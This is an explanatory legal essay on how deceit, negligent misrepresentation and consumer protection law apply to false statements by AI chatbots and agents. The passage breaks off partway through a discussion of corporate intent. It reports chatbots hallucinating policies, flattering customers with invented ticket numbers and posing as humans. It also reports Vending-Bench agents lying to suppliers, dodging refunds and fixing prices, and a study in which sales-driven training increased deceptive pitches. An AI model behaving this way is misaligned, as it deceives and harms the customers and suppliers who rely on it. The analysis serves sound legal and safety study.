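# Consumer protection and misrepresentation law applied to deceptive AI outputs

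## How AI systems mislead people, and what each branch of law requires

Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to act, usually to enter a deal. Courts have given remedies for it for centuries, and modern consumer statutes also forbid businesses to mislead their customers. Most of these rules developed around human speakers, such as a director who signed a prospectus or a banker who vouched for a client. Companies now also use software to answer customers, and much of it runs on large language models, programs that generate text from statistical patterns in their training text. These programs sometimes produce false statements that no human chose to make, and courts and regulators have had to work out which of the older rules apply to them.

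In November 2022 Jake Moffatt of Vancouver, whose grandmother had just died, used Air Canada's website chatbot while booking a flight to Toronto. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare and should "kindly do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer, which the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes reproduces on his site, downes.ca. According to Information Age, the airline's actual policy required passengers to apply before they booked. Air Canada refused the refund.

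This sentence contradicted the airline's own terms, which is good evidence that nobody at the airline wanted it. It is less clear whether a person wrote it, because many chatbots in 2022 assembled their answers from text that people had prepared, and Air Canada did not explain how its own worked. With a language model, there is much less doubt. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* describes how the support bot of Cursor, a coding tool, announced a policy that the company then said did not exist. If Moffatt's sentence came from a similar chatbot, no employee wrote it or knew of it when the customer relied on it, yet it still cost the customer the difference between two fares.

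### Four ways AI outputs mislead

On that supposition, the refund sentence is a hallucination, false content that an AI system presents as fact. The University of Sydney (2026) explains, in a piece on the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, that a language model has no access to today's prices unless someone connects it to a live database, and that it may produce old ones if the connection is weak. Woolworths' AI agent quoted wrong prices. It also talked to customers about its mother, but it did so from a script that the company had supplied and removed after complaints. The two faults may look alike to a shopper, but only the scripted one has a human author whose knowledge a court could examine. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* separates a wrong number or name from a "confabulation", where the system fills a gap with something that sounds right. An invented refund policy is a confabulation,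 and a customer who reads it in the company's own support channel has little reason to doubt it.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is true. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. CX Foundation (2026) reports that in April 2026 Facebook's AI support agent gave a customer an invented ticket number, apparently to satisfy him. A customer who has a ticket number will probably stop pressing his complaint, so a pleasing falsehood can do as much damage as a wrong price.

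Some false statements are about the system itself. That Privacy Guy's *Bolt's ChatBot Runs Amok* describes how the delivery company Bolt's chatbot acknowledged that a food item was missing but twice refused a refund. The chatbot switched personas between refusals, which made an automated refusal look like a human review. This is one privacy advocate's account, and it does not establish whether anyone at Bolt designed the switch. *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, from KSL in Utah, reports customer Robert Brown's account of a chat in which his home warranty company agreed to pay $3,000 towards a new air conditioner. Brown had believed he was writing to a person.

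Training that rewards results can also produce deception. Engineers score a system on some outcome, such as sales closed or complaints resolved, and adjust it towards whatever scored well. If a false promise of a refund closes a sale, and the score records only the sale, training makes the system more likely to make false promises. This can happen without anyone asking for a lie. A lawyer would still view it quite differently from a random error about fares, because someone chose the score and the false promise serves the company's interest in a way that the error does not.

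### Developers, deployers and what a company claims about its AI

A chatbot's developer and deployer may be different companies. The developer builds the AI model or system, and the deployer offers it to its own customers. An airline that buys a chatbot from a software firm is a deployer, and the customer will usually deal only with the airline. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes the view in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. This is guidance, not a court ruling, but the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

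On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, which had linked two local publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the ruling, reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The claimants were businesses that the summaries maligned, not consumers who acted on them, so the case bears more on whose statement an AI output is than on misrepresentation itself.

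The AI's own statements also differ from a company's claims about its AI. If a software firm advertises that its assistant never invents policies, a human wrote that advertisement and a court can ask what the firm knew when it ran it, so ordinary advertising law applies without adjustment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, takes the view that selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, and that making an objective claim in an advertisement implies having some basis for it. On that view, a chatbot's false answers are evidence against the firm that sold it as reliable, whatever the legal status of the answers themselves.

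### The elements compared

Four branches of law bear on the refund sentence. The table below gives their usual requirements, though details vary between countries. "Rescission" means undoing a contract, so each side gives back what it received.

| Branch | State of mind required | Reliance and loss | Who can sue | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit (civil fraud) | Knowledge that the statement is false, or no honest belief in it | Claimant must prove both | The person deceived | Damages, and rescission of any contract that resulted |
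| Negligent misrepresentation | None, but the speaker must have lacked reasonable care and owed the listener that care | Claimant must prove both, and the reliance must be reasonable | The person to whom the speaker owed care | Damages |
| Innocent misrepresentation | None | The statement must have induced the contract; no proof of loss | The other party to the contract | Rescission |
| Unfair or deceptive practices | Usually none | A regulator need prove neither; a person who wants damages must show loss that the practice caused | Regulators everywhere; consumers too under EU, Australian and US state law | Orders to stop, fines, sometimes compensation |

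All but the last depend on a false statement of fact. The refund sentence is such a statement because it describes terms that supposedly already existed. The $3,000 in Brown's case looks more like a promise about the future, which contract law mainly governs.

### Deceit

The leading definition of deceit in the common law, the judge-made law that England shares with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the American states, comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889). A special Act of Parliament allowed the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company to run steam trams if the Board of Trade consented. The company's 1883 prospectus claimed a right to use steam without mentioning this condition. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company collapsed. Peek sued five directors. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for the directors because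 they had honestly believed what they published.

Under Lord Herschell's test, a claimant proves fraud by showing that the defendant made a false representation knowingly, "without belief in its truth", or recklessly, not caring whether it was true or false. He considered recklessness a form of lacking belief. An honest belief, even a foolish one, therefore defeats the claim. If the grounds for a belief were poor, a court may conclude that the defendant did not hold it, but carelessness alone is not fraud. Motive does not matter, so a person who knowingly states a falsehood commits fraud even if he meant no harm. The claimant must also show that the defendant meant him to act on the statement, that he did act on it, and that he suffered a loss as a result. The case digest *Unclear Words Insufficient as Representation* quotes Lord Blackburn's holding that a court may infer inducement where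 the statement was likely to induce a contract and the claimant then entered one.

The statement made to Moffatt easily meets most of these requirements. It was false, he booked in reliance on it, and he lost money. The state of mind is harder to establish. Lord Herschell's explanation of "without belief in its truth" does not cover the company, although the literal words do, since nobody there believed the statement. He had in mind a person who asserts something while conscious that he does not know whether it is true, and he went through the evidence of the tramway directors one by one to see what each had believed. More recent English law supports this reading. According to Maitland Chambers' summary of *FoodCo UK LLP v Henry Boot Developments* (2010), a case about predictions made to prospective tenants, the speaker had to understand the representation in the sense that made it false.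 Nobody at the hypothetical airline had seen the sentence, so nobody there understood it in any sense.

A claimant has a better route through what managers knew about the chatbot in general. Lord Herschell added in *Derry v Peek* that a man who "had shut his eyes to the facts", or purposely avoided inquiry, was as fraudulent as one who lied outright. Brown's account from Utah suggests the kind of evidence a claimant would need. When he complained, he says, the company's representative told him that the AI had been running for about a week and was "miscommunicating to people". It would be hard to maintain that managers honestly believed the chatbot's answers if they knew this during that week and left it running, but not if they first learned of the problem from Brown. Even if they knew earlier, they knew only that the chatbot tended to miscommunicate, not that it had made the promise to Brown,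 and *Derry v Peek* does not directly address whether that is enough.

Lord Herschell reached his conclusion "with some reluctance". He thought there was much to be said for making people who issue a prospectus liable for carelessness, but that Parliament should create that liability, rather than judges stretching the meaning of fraud. Negligence law and consumer statutes later came to cover careless misstatements.

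### Negligent and innocent misrepresentation

For most of the following century, a person who lost money through a careless statement had no claim unless he had a contract with the speaker or some relationship of special trust. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) changed this. Advertising agents wanted to know whether a client was creditworthy, and the client's bankers gave a careless favourable answer. The claim failed because the bankers had given their answer "without responsibility", but the House of Lords held that they would otherwise have owed the agents a duty of care. The case digest *Banker’s Liability for Negligent Reference* quotes Lord Morris, who said the duty arises where someone gives information in a position where others could reasonably rely on his skill or inquiries, and knows or should know that they will. Lord Devlin emphasised consent, requiring the speaker to have taken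 on responsibility for the statement, expressly or by implication, in a relationship "equivalent to contract".

Later judges tried broader formulas, including a three-part test of foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship, and fairness. In *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court returned to assumption of responsibility as the foundation of the claim and tied it closely to reasonable reliance. A borrower's solicitor had emailed the lender that the whole loan was being repaid, when the agreement was to repay £495,000 and the lender was to keep its security over the remaining property. The lender released all its security without checking its own file and lost almost £370,000. The court called the email grossly careless but still found for the solicitor, because a commercial lender could not reasonably rely on the other side's description of a deal it had itself agreed.

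A claimant in negligent misrepresentation needs a false statement, a duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance, and loss. No employee has to have known of the refund sentence, so negligence fits AI outputs much better than deceit does. The duty seems easy to establish. A company that opens a chat window for questions about fares invites customers to act on the answers, and *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post in Syracuse University's journal of science and technology law, argues that the branding and the official customer-service role give customers no reason to check them. A Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation in 2024. The airline had argued that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. A similar argument succeeded for the solicitor in *Steel*, but the lender in that case had its own file to check, while everything Moffatt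 could have checked came from the airline.

Lack of care may be harder to prove in other cases. The CMA's guidance suggests that a careful deployer tests the agent before release, has someone with experience review its refund answers, and corrects it quickly when it goes wrong. A company that did all this and still produced one false answer in a hundred thousand might well escape liability, though its customer would have lost just as much. The developer has usually assumed no responsibility towards an airline passenger it has never heard of, so a claim against it under *Hedley Byrne* would probably fail unless the developer itself offers the chatbot to the public.

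Innocent misrepresentation covers a false statement by someone who was neither dishonest nor careless. The remedy is rescission, which came from the courts of equity, where a bargain could be undone even if the common law offered nothing. Lord Bramwell summarised the rule in *Derry v Peek*, saying that a material misrepresentation, though not fraudulent, may entitle the other party to rescind the contract where that is still possible. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it did not know about the refund sentence. But rescission is nearly useless to Moffatt, because he had already taken the flight and could not give it back. If he had discovered the error before departure, he could have asked for his whole fare back, which is more than the discount, but he would have had no seat. Rescission also does not help where the false answer comes after the purchase, because the answer cannot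 have induced the contract.

In English law, section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 shifts the burden of proof to the party who made a misrepresentation before a contract. That party owes damages unless it proves that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, until the contract was made. This wording may be awkward for a company whose chatbot invented the statement, because the company can prove that it took care but can hardly prove that it believed a sentence it had never read.

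### Unfair and deceptive practices

Consumer statutes, by contrast, mostly apply an effect-based standard, which depends on how a statement affects its audience, not on what the speaker meant.

In the United States, section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The Act does not define deception, so the working definition comes from the *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), a letter the agency sent to Congress over the dissent of two commissioners. Under that definition, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. The agency does not have to show that anyone was deceived.

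The FTC judges a statement by how a reasonable consumer, meaning an ordinary buyer, would likely react to it. A company is not liable for every unusual interpretation, but if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Where a practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group, such as a terminally ill person when a seller markets a supposed cure to the terminally ill. By the same logic, an answer about bereavement fares should probably be judged by how a recently bereaved person booking in a hurry would understand it. The link to the real policy would not help the airline much. The FTC warns that accurate text may fail to correct a false headline, and that a seller who uses deception to make first contact may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

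A falsehood is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, partly because, as the Supreme Court reasoned, a business promotes what it thinks consumers care about. That reasoning has little force when an AI system generates a claim that no one at the business selected. This does not matter in the refund case, because the FTC also presumes that information about cost is material. It could matter if the system hallucinated about something no seller would have thought to mention. The agency might then need a survey or testimony to prove materiality.

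Unfairness is a separate test and does not require a false statement. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, sets out its three parts: the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers do not outweigh it. Congress has since written the test into section 5. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, so a chatbot that repeats the refund sentence to thousands of travellers is a more likely target than one that produced it once. The linked policy page is relevant to whether travellers could have avoided the loss, and the company would point to the benefits of fast and cheap service. The FTC would generally find deception easier to prove when a statement is plainly false. Unfairness is more useful against a bot that says nothing untrue but wears customers down until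 they give up a claim.

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so a passenger in Moffatt's position would have to use state consumer law or one of the common-law claims. The FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction, according to a legal outline published by NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers, and it need not prove actual injury in deception cases. Getting refunds for customers is harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the injunction power does not cover them.

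The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, treats a practice as unfair under article 5 if it falls short of professional diligence, roughly the skill and care expected of an honest trader, and materially distorts the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or is likely to. Article 5 also classes misleading and aggressive practices as unfair, and an annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. To be a misleading action under article 6, a practice must contain false information on one of several listed subjects, or be likely to deceive the average consumer about one of them even if the information is accurate. It must also be likely to cause a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Article 7 applies a similar test to the omission of material information.

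That decision can be a purchase, but the directive's definition of a "transactional decision" also includes exercising a contractual right and choosing to do nothing.

 

The European Union thereby extended the rules to complaints and refund claims, and the European Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* page confirms that the rules apply before, during and after a sale. The refund sentence could mislead a traveller into booking at full price and later claiming a refund under terms that did not exist.

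The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on a very similar human error. A Hungarian cable subscriber who wanted to cancel asked his provider, UPC, which period his last payment covered. UPC gave him the wrong date, and he ended up paying for extra days. In 2015 the court held that this was a misleading practice even though it affected only one customer, UPC had not intended it, and he could have found the right date himself. It also held that a practice that meets the test in article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is unfair without separate proof that the trader lacked diligence. The answer would probably be the same if software had supplied the date. National authorities enforce the directive, and a 2019 amendment also requires member states to give harmed consumers their own remedies, including compensation.

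Australia has the shortest rule. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, *Misleading or deceptive conduct*, forbids conduct in trade or commerce that misleads or deceives people or is likely to do so. It does not require intent, knowledge or carelessness. An open textbook from the Council of Australian University Librarians (CAUL) describes the section as a norm of conduct and not a cause of action in itself, so a claimant has to combine it with other provisions of the same law. Section 236 lets a person who suffers loss because of the conduct claim damages, and section 232 lets the regulator or anyone else seek an injunction. A passenger who booked because of the refund sentence could sue for the fare difference without showing that the airline was careless. He would still have to show that the airline, and not merely its software, had engaged in the conduct. That depends on the rules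 of attribution, which determine whose acts and knowledge count as a company's own.

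## Fraud when an AI agent lies and no human knows

In experiments, newer AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction, have had the correct figure in the text they were working from but given a different one to someone they were bargaining with, to the business's benefit. This is more troubling than a chatbot's wrong answer about fares, which may be only an error. A person who did the same would probably commit deceit, because they would know the statement was false and intend the other side to rely on it. It is much harder to say who commits deceit when no person has read the message.

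### A simulated vending business

One such experiment is *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. A language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the location. The model searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, and stocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the fictional company that employs the model offers no help. Andon Labs tells the model that profit is its primary goal and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

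Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took the test in February 2026, with an instruction to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). According to Inc., it finished with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then, after thinking it over, decided not to pay. Its review of the year, quoted by Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had "saved hundreds of dollars over the year". The model also told a supplier that it was "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you", although it had also ordered from the supplier's competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%.

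The $3.50 refund is a weaker example of deceit than it looks. The only fact a promise states is that the speaker intends to keep it, so a clerk who meant to pay and then changed her mind has broken a promise without committing fraud. Nobody can say with confidence whether the model "meant" to pay when it wrote to the customer. It would be different if the model had already decided to keep the money when it wrote that the refund was on its way. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) does describe Opus 4.6 and two later models as lying about paying refunds. The supplier has a clearer claim than the customer, because the statement about exclusivity concerned existing facts and apparently won the discount.

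Andon Labs has repeated the test on newer models. In May 2026, it found no deception by Opus 4.8, although the model still fixed prices with competitors and earned much less than Opus 4.7. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the next model, Claude Fable 5, had falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting less. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes similar conduct by Opus 5. Andon Labs published its newest runs in September in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The balances below are averages over five or six runs.

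| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct towards suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, and to customers about refunds |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds |
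| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |

The model that earned the most did not lie, so a model can evidently do well on this test without deception. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, which suggests that one model's honesty does not reliably predict how the same developer's other models will behave.

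Models often get prices wrong by mistake, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it can draw on as it writes) or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but not received. The competitor matched the false quote. A human buyer who did the same would risk being sued for deceit. The highest court of Massachusetts allowed such a claim in *Kabatchnick v Hanover-Elm Building Corp* (1952), where a tenant alleged that his landlord had invented a rival offer to push up the rent.

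### Models trained to win sales

Vending-Bench tests models as their developers release them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, examined what happens when training rewards sales. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products based on Amazon descriptions. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personas, who each chose a pitch and explained the choice.

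El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the pitch that most customers preferred, discarded the other, and adjusted the model to make the winning pitch more likely. The training minimises the average of −log π(*m* | *a*), where π(*m* | *a*) is the probability that the model writes the winning pitch *m* given the product description *a*. This formula has no term for whether *m* is true. The other method, text feedback, uses the same objective and also trains the model to predict what the customers said about both pitches.

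To measure the effect, El and Zou used 1,024 fresh products and had GPT-4o compare each pitch with the product description it was based on. The untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case did not mention the material. After training with text feedback, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description does not mention silicone.

| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresenting pitches, before and after |
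|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning of Llama produced the sales gain and raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise. A "sale" here means that a simulated customer preferred a pitch; nobody bought anything. In absolute terms, the 14.0% rise is about three extra false pitches per thousand. That is small for any one customer, but a company that sent a million pitches would send roughly 3,200 more false ones. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation, 57%, with almost no gain in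 sales, so the idea that models trade honesty for sales fits Llama better than Qwen.

El and Zou also showed pairs of descriptions to real people, who preferred those written by the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This supports using simulated customers to measure appeal, but it does not show that people preferred the descriptions because of their false claims.

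The most important detail for fraud law is probably that misrepresentation rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. An engineer who wrote those instructions could truthfully say that he didn't want the models to lie.

Both experiments show that language models can write commercially useful falsehoods that nobody asked for, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in real businesses. A real deployer would probably add rules about refunds and honesty to the model's instructions, and its staff would see at least some of the complaints. Some models also recognise that the setting is artificial. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Perhaps Fable 5 would have paid a real customer, but Andon Labs is inclined to see such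 reasoning as rationalisation. It notes that the same model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before pursuing it.

The profit-only instruction makes the experiment less realistic, but if a company really did tell its agent to do "whatever it takes", a claimant could use that written instruction as evidence in court.

### Looking for someone who knew

An AI system is not a legal person, so a deceived supplier would have to sue the company that used it. Suing the employer is routine when a human employee lies. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), the House of Lords held a firm of solicitors liable for its managing clerk's fraud on a client, although the firm knew nothing about it. So if a purchasing clerk had written the email about the $1.00 sodas, his employer would be liable in deceit. But an employer is liable in this way only if the employee committed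 a wrong, which software cannot do.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that this difficulty is smaller than it appears. They would treat AI systems as agents without legal personality and use existing doctrines to attribute the systems' actions to identifiable human principals. In their view, courts infer, impute and sometimes invent intent to allocate blame and manage risk, so legal intent has never simply described a person's state of mind.

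This works well for conduct, because the email is the company's email, much as the UK regulator's guidance treats an AI agent's statements as the business's own. Deceit also requires a state of mind, and the only candidate is the text in the agent's log. A log that records a price of $1.35, followed by an email that gives it as $1.00, is better evidence than claimants have in most fraud cases. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its output, and no officer of the company had seen it. A finding of fraud also has serious consequences, including punitive damages in many American states, and courts have reserved it for people who behaved dishonestly.

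### Quoine v B2C2

A more conventional approach is to look for the human who set up the software. The leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute about cryptocurrency trades between computer programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had largely written. The software normally calculated its prices from the other orders on the exchange. When there were too few orders to do this, Boonen had programmed it to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin each. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped the exchange's own program from placing orders, and the market emptied of orders. Quoine's system then classed some customers who had traded with borrowed funds as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the only price on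 offer. Cryptonewz (2020) reports that 309 ether changed hands for 3,092 bitcoin. This was about 250 times the market price.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the seven trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew it. Quoine argued that the customers would never have agreed to such a price on purpose. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

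RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that four of the five judges considered the state of mind of Boonen, the programmer, relevant because such programs are bound by the parameters that the programmer sets. The majority asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that mistake. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the relevant period ran from the programming until the contract was formed, whereas the trial court had considered only the time of programming.

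The majority concluded from Boonen's conduct that he had no such knowledge. Asia Law Network mentions his email to Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which he would have been unlikely to send if he had planned to exploit a failure. He had not foreseen the chain of failures that led to the trades. The defence of mistake failed, and Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

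Lord Mance dissented. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), his approach allowed the knowledge to come after the trade, provided that the parties recognised a fundamental mistake as soon as they learned what their computers had done. A human trader would have noticed a price 250 times too high before accepting it. Under his approach, a company could not keep a windfall merely because it had replaced that trader with software.

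*Quoine* concerned mistake in contract, and only some of its reasoning carries over to fraud. The most useful part is the majority's view that Boonen's knowledge of the kind of trade his program would make could have been enough, even if he knew of no individual trade. By analogy, a manager who programs an agent to quote false prices commits deceit even if he never sees the emails, as he would if he gave the same instruction to an innocent clerk. This partly answers a question that *Derry v Peek* left open, which is whether general knowledge about a system's statements can replace knowledge of the one that misled the claimant.

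The majority's alternative test of what a programmer ought to have known cannot apply to deceit, because an honest belief defeats the claim even if it was careless. Deceit also depends on what the defendant knew about his own statement, whereas the question about Boonen was whether he knew of somebody else's error. B2C2's program made no false statement, since its offer to sell at 10 bitcoin was a real offer at that price.

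Lord Mance's use of later knowledge fits deceit badly, because a company that discovers the soda email a month after the supplier cut its price was not dishonest when the supplier relied on it. His approach is better suited to undoing a bargain than to awarding damages for fraud. Later knowledge may still help the supplier if it comes before the deal is made. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice correctly stated its income, but the income collapsed before the buyer signed, and the English Court of Appeal held that he should have corrected the figure. Similarly, if a manager reads the false quote while negotiations are still open and says nothing, the supplier can argue that the manager knowingly let it rely on a falsehood.

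### When no programmer chose the behaviour

A court could ask Boonen why he wrote the 10-bitcoin rule, but nobody wrote a rule telling Opus 5.5 to claim a price of $1.00 when it had paid $1.35. That behaviour came from numerical settings adjusted in training, combined with a page or so of instructions about a vending business. Kingsley Napley, a law firm commenting on the trial court's decision in *Quoine*, thought the case might have been much harder if B2C2's software had chosen its own price limits. The firm also noted that the trial court had left disputes about AI to later judges.

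It is also unclear who the programmer would be. Anthropic's staff trained the model without knowing about the vending business, while whoever wrote the instructions knew the business but had no part in the training. Neither group knew about the quote, and each could honestly say so if asked separately what it believed.

The wording of the majority's test is also a poor fit for a system whose output is mostly true, because it concerns an offer that only a mistaken party would ever accept, such as a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. Someone who knows that 2.6% of a model's pitches contain a misrepresentation still has good reason to think any given pitch is accurate. In El and Zou's experiment, the person who set up the training would pass the test easily because he told the model to be truthful, even though the training he chose made misrepresentation more common.

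### Recklessness after a warning

A claimant might do better to focus on what the company learned once the agent was running. A company that keeps using its agent to negotiate after learning that it invents competing quotes looks much like the reckless speaker described in *Derry v Peek*.

*Quoine* offers some support for this argument. *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article on the Singapore Law Review's website, explains that the doctrine of mistake also applies if the programmer or user becomes aware of the other party's likely mistake after writing the program but lets it run to exploit the mistake. Gervais and Nay discuss recklessness in deploying AI, although under criminal law. The argument is attractive because a human manager did know something, so it needs no new theory of what a company is.

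It is hard to say how much the manager must know. Every company that deploys a language model knows the model will sometimes produce falsehoods. If that knowledge were enough, every deployer, however careful, would be committing fraud from its first day, and the distinction *Derry v Peek* drew between dishonesty and carelessness would disappear. If the manager must know about the particular message, the argument is almost useless, since he will rarely have read the message in time.

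The sensible position probably lies between these and depends on whether the manager knows of a specific, recurring falsehood. If he has read ten emails in which the agent invented a supplier's price, he can hardly claim an honest belief in the eleventh. But if he has only a test report showing that a small percentage of pitches misdescribe a product in some way, he can honestly believe each one, even if he is careless to send them out unchecked. Recklessness is therefore a workable basis for fraud when falsehoods are frequent and specific, but a much weaker one when they are rare. Rare falsehoods may still mislead thousands of people at the volumes companies can now automate.

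Warnings also go out of date. Andon Labs' reports of deception by Opus 4.6 were public, so a company that then used the model to negotiate with suppliers could not claim that nobody had raised the issue, though it could argue that its own instructions were quite different from the benchmark's. If it had since moved to Opus 4.8, it could cite a report that found no deception. A court would probably give more weight to complaints about the company's own agent, such as the week of "miscommunicating" in the Utah home warranty case.

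This gives companies a reason not to read their agents' messages, because a company that never reads them will receive fewer warnings. Lord Herschell's remark about purposely avoiding inquiry covers a manager who suspects a problem and tells his staff not to look, but it does not obviously cover one who never thought to set up monitoring, whose failure is ordinary negligence. People whom the agent misleads before the first warning have no claim in deceit. Florida's fraud claim against OpenAI may let a court consider what a company has to know about its own system.

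### Pooling what employees know

In a large company, the evidence that an AI agent is lying may be spread across several employees. An engineer may have seen the agent invent quotes during testing, a purchasing clerk may know the real prices, and someone in another office may have an angry letter from a supplier, yet none of them realizes that the company is deceiving anyone. A court could combine what they know and treat the company as knowing all of it.

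An American appeals court accepted a version of this in *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), upholding the conviction of a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. The argument in favour is that a company benefits from dividing work among many people and should not escape liability because of how it divided that work.

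Courts have mostly refused to establish fraud by combining what different people knew. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, but the agent who recommended it to the buyers did not. The English Court of Appeal found no fraud. The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, had reasoned that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one. A US appeals court took a similar approach to securities fraud in *Southland Securities v INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), looking at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the statement instead of the staff's collective knowledge. This seems right as an account of dishonesty. A company whose departments do not share information is badly organised, and negligence law already deals with that. If managers kept the departments apart in order to stay ignorant, a claimant can rely on that deliberate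 ignorance without combining different people's knowledge.

AI agents make pooling even less useful. Even if a court combined everything the employees knew, that knowledge might not include the agent's false quote, which is recorded only in a log. In Vending-Bench, a single agent buys the stock, sets the prices and answers the complaints, so there are no employees whose knowledge a court could combine. A real company would get closer to this as it automated more of its work. A court could decide that a company knows whatever its computers have stored, but companies store far more than anyone could read, so almost any false statement would then count as a knowing one.

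### Systems intentionality

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company shows its intentions through the systems, policies and practices it adopts. Under this theory, which she calls systems intentionality, a court should examine how a system works and what it is set up to achieve, instead of searching for a manager with a guilty mind.

The High Court of Australia gave the theory some support in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. The college used recruiting agents, who posed a known risk of signing up people who did not understand the debt or could not do the course. As safeguards, staff telephoned new students to check on their enrolment and, before the debt fell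 due, the college withdrew those who had shown no sign of studying. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards. The revenue at issue, which came from students who were unsuitable or did not know what they had joined, was about $54 million, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*.

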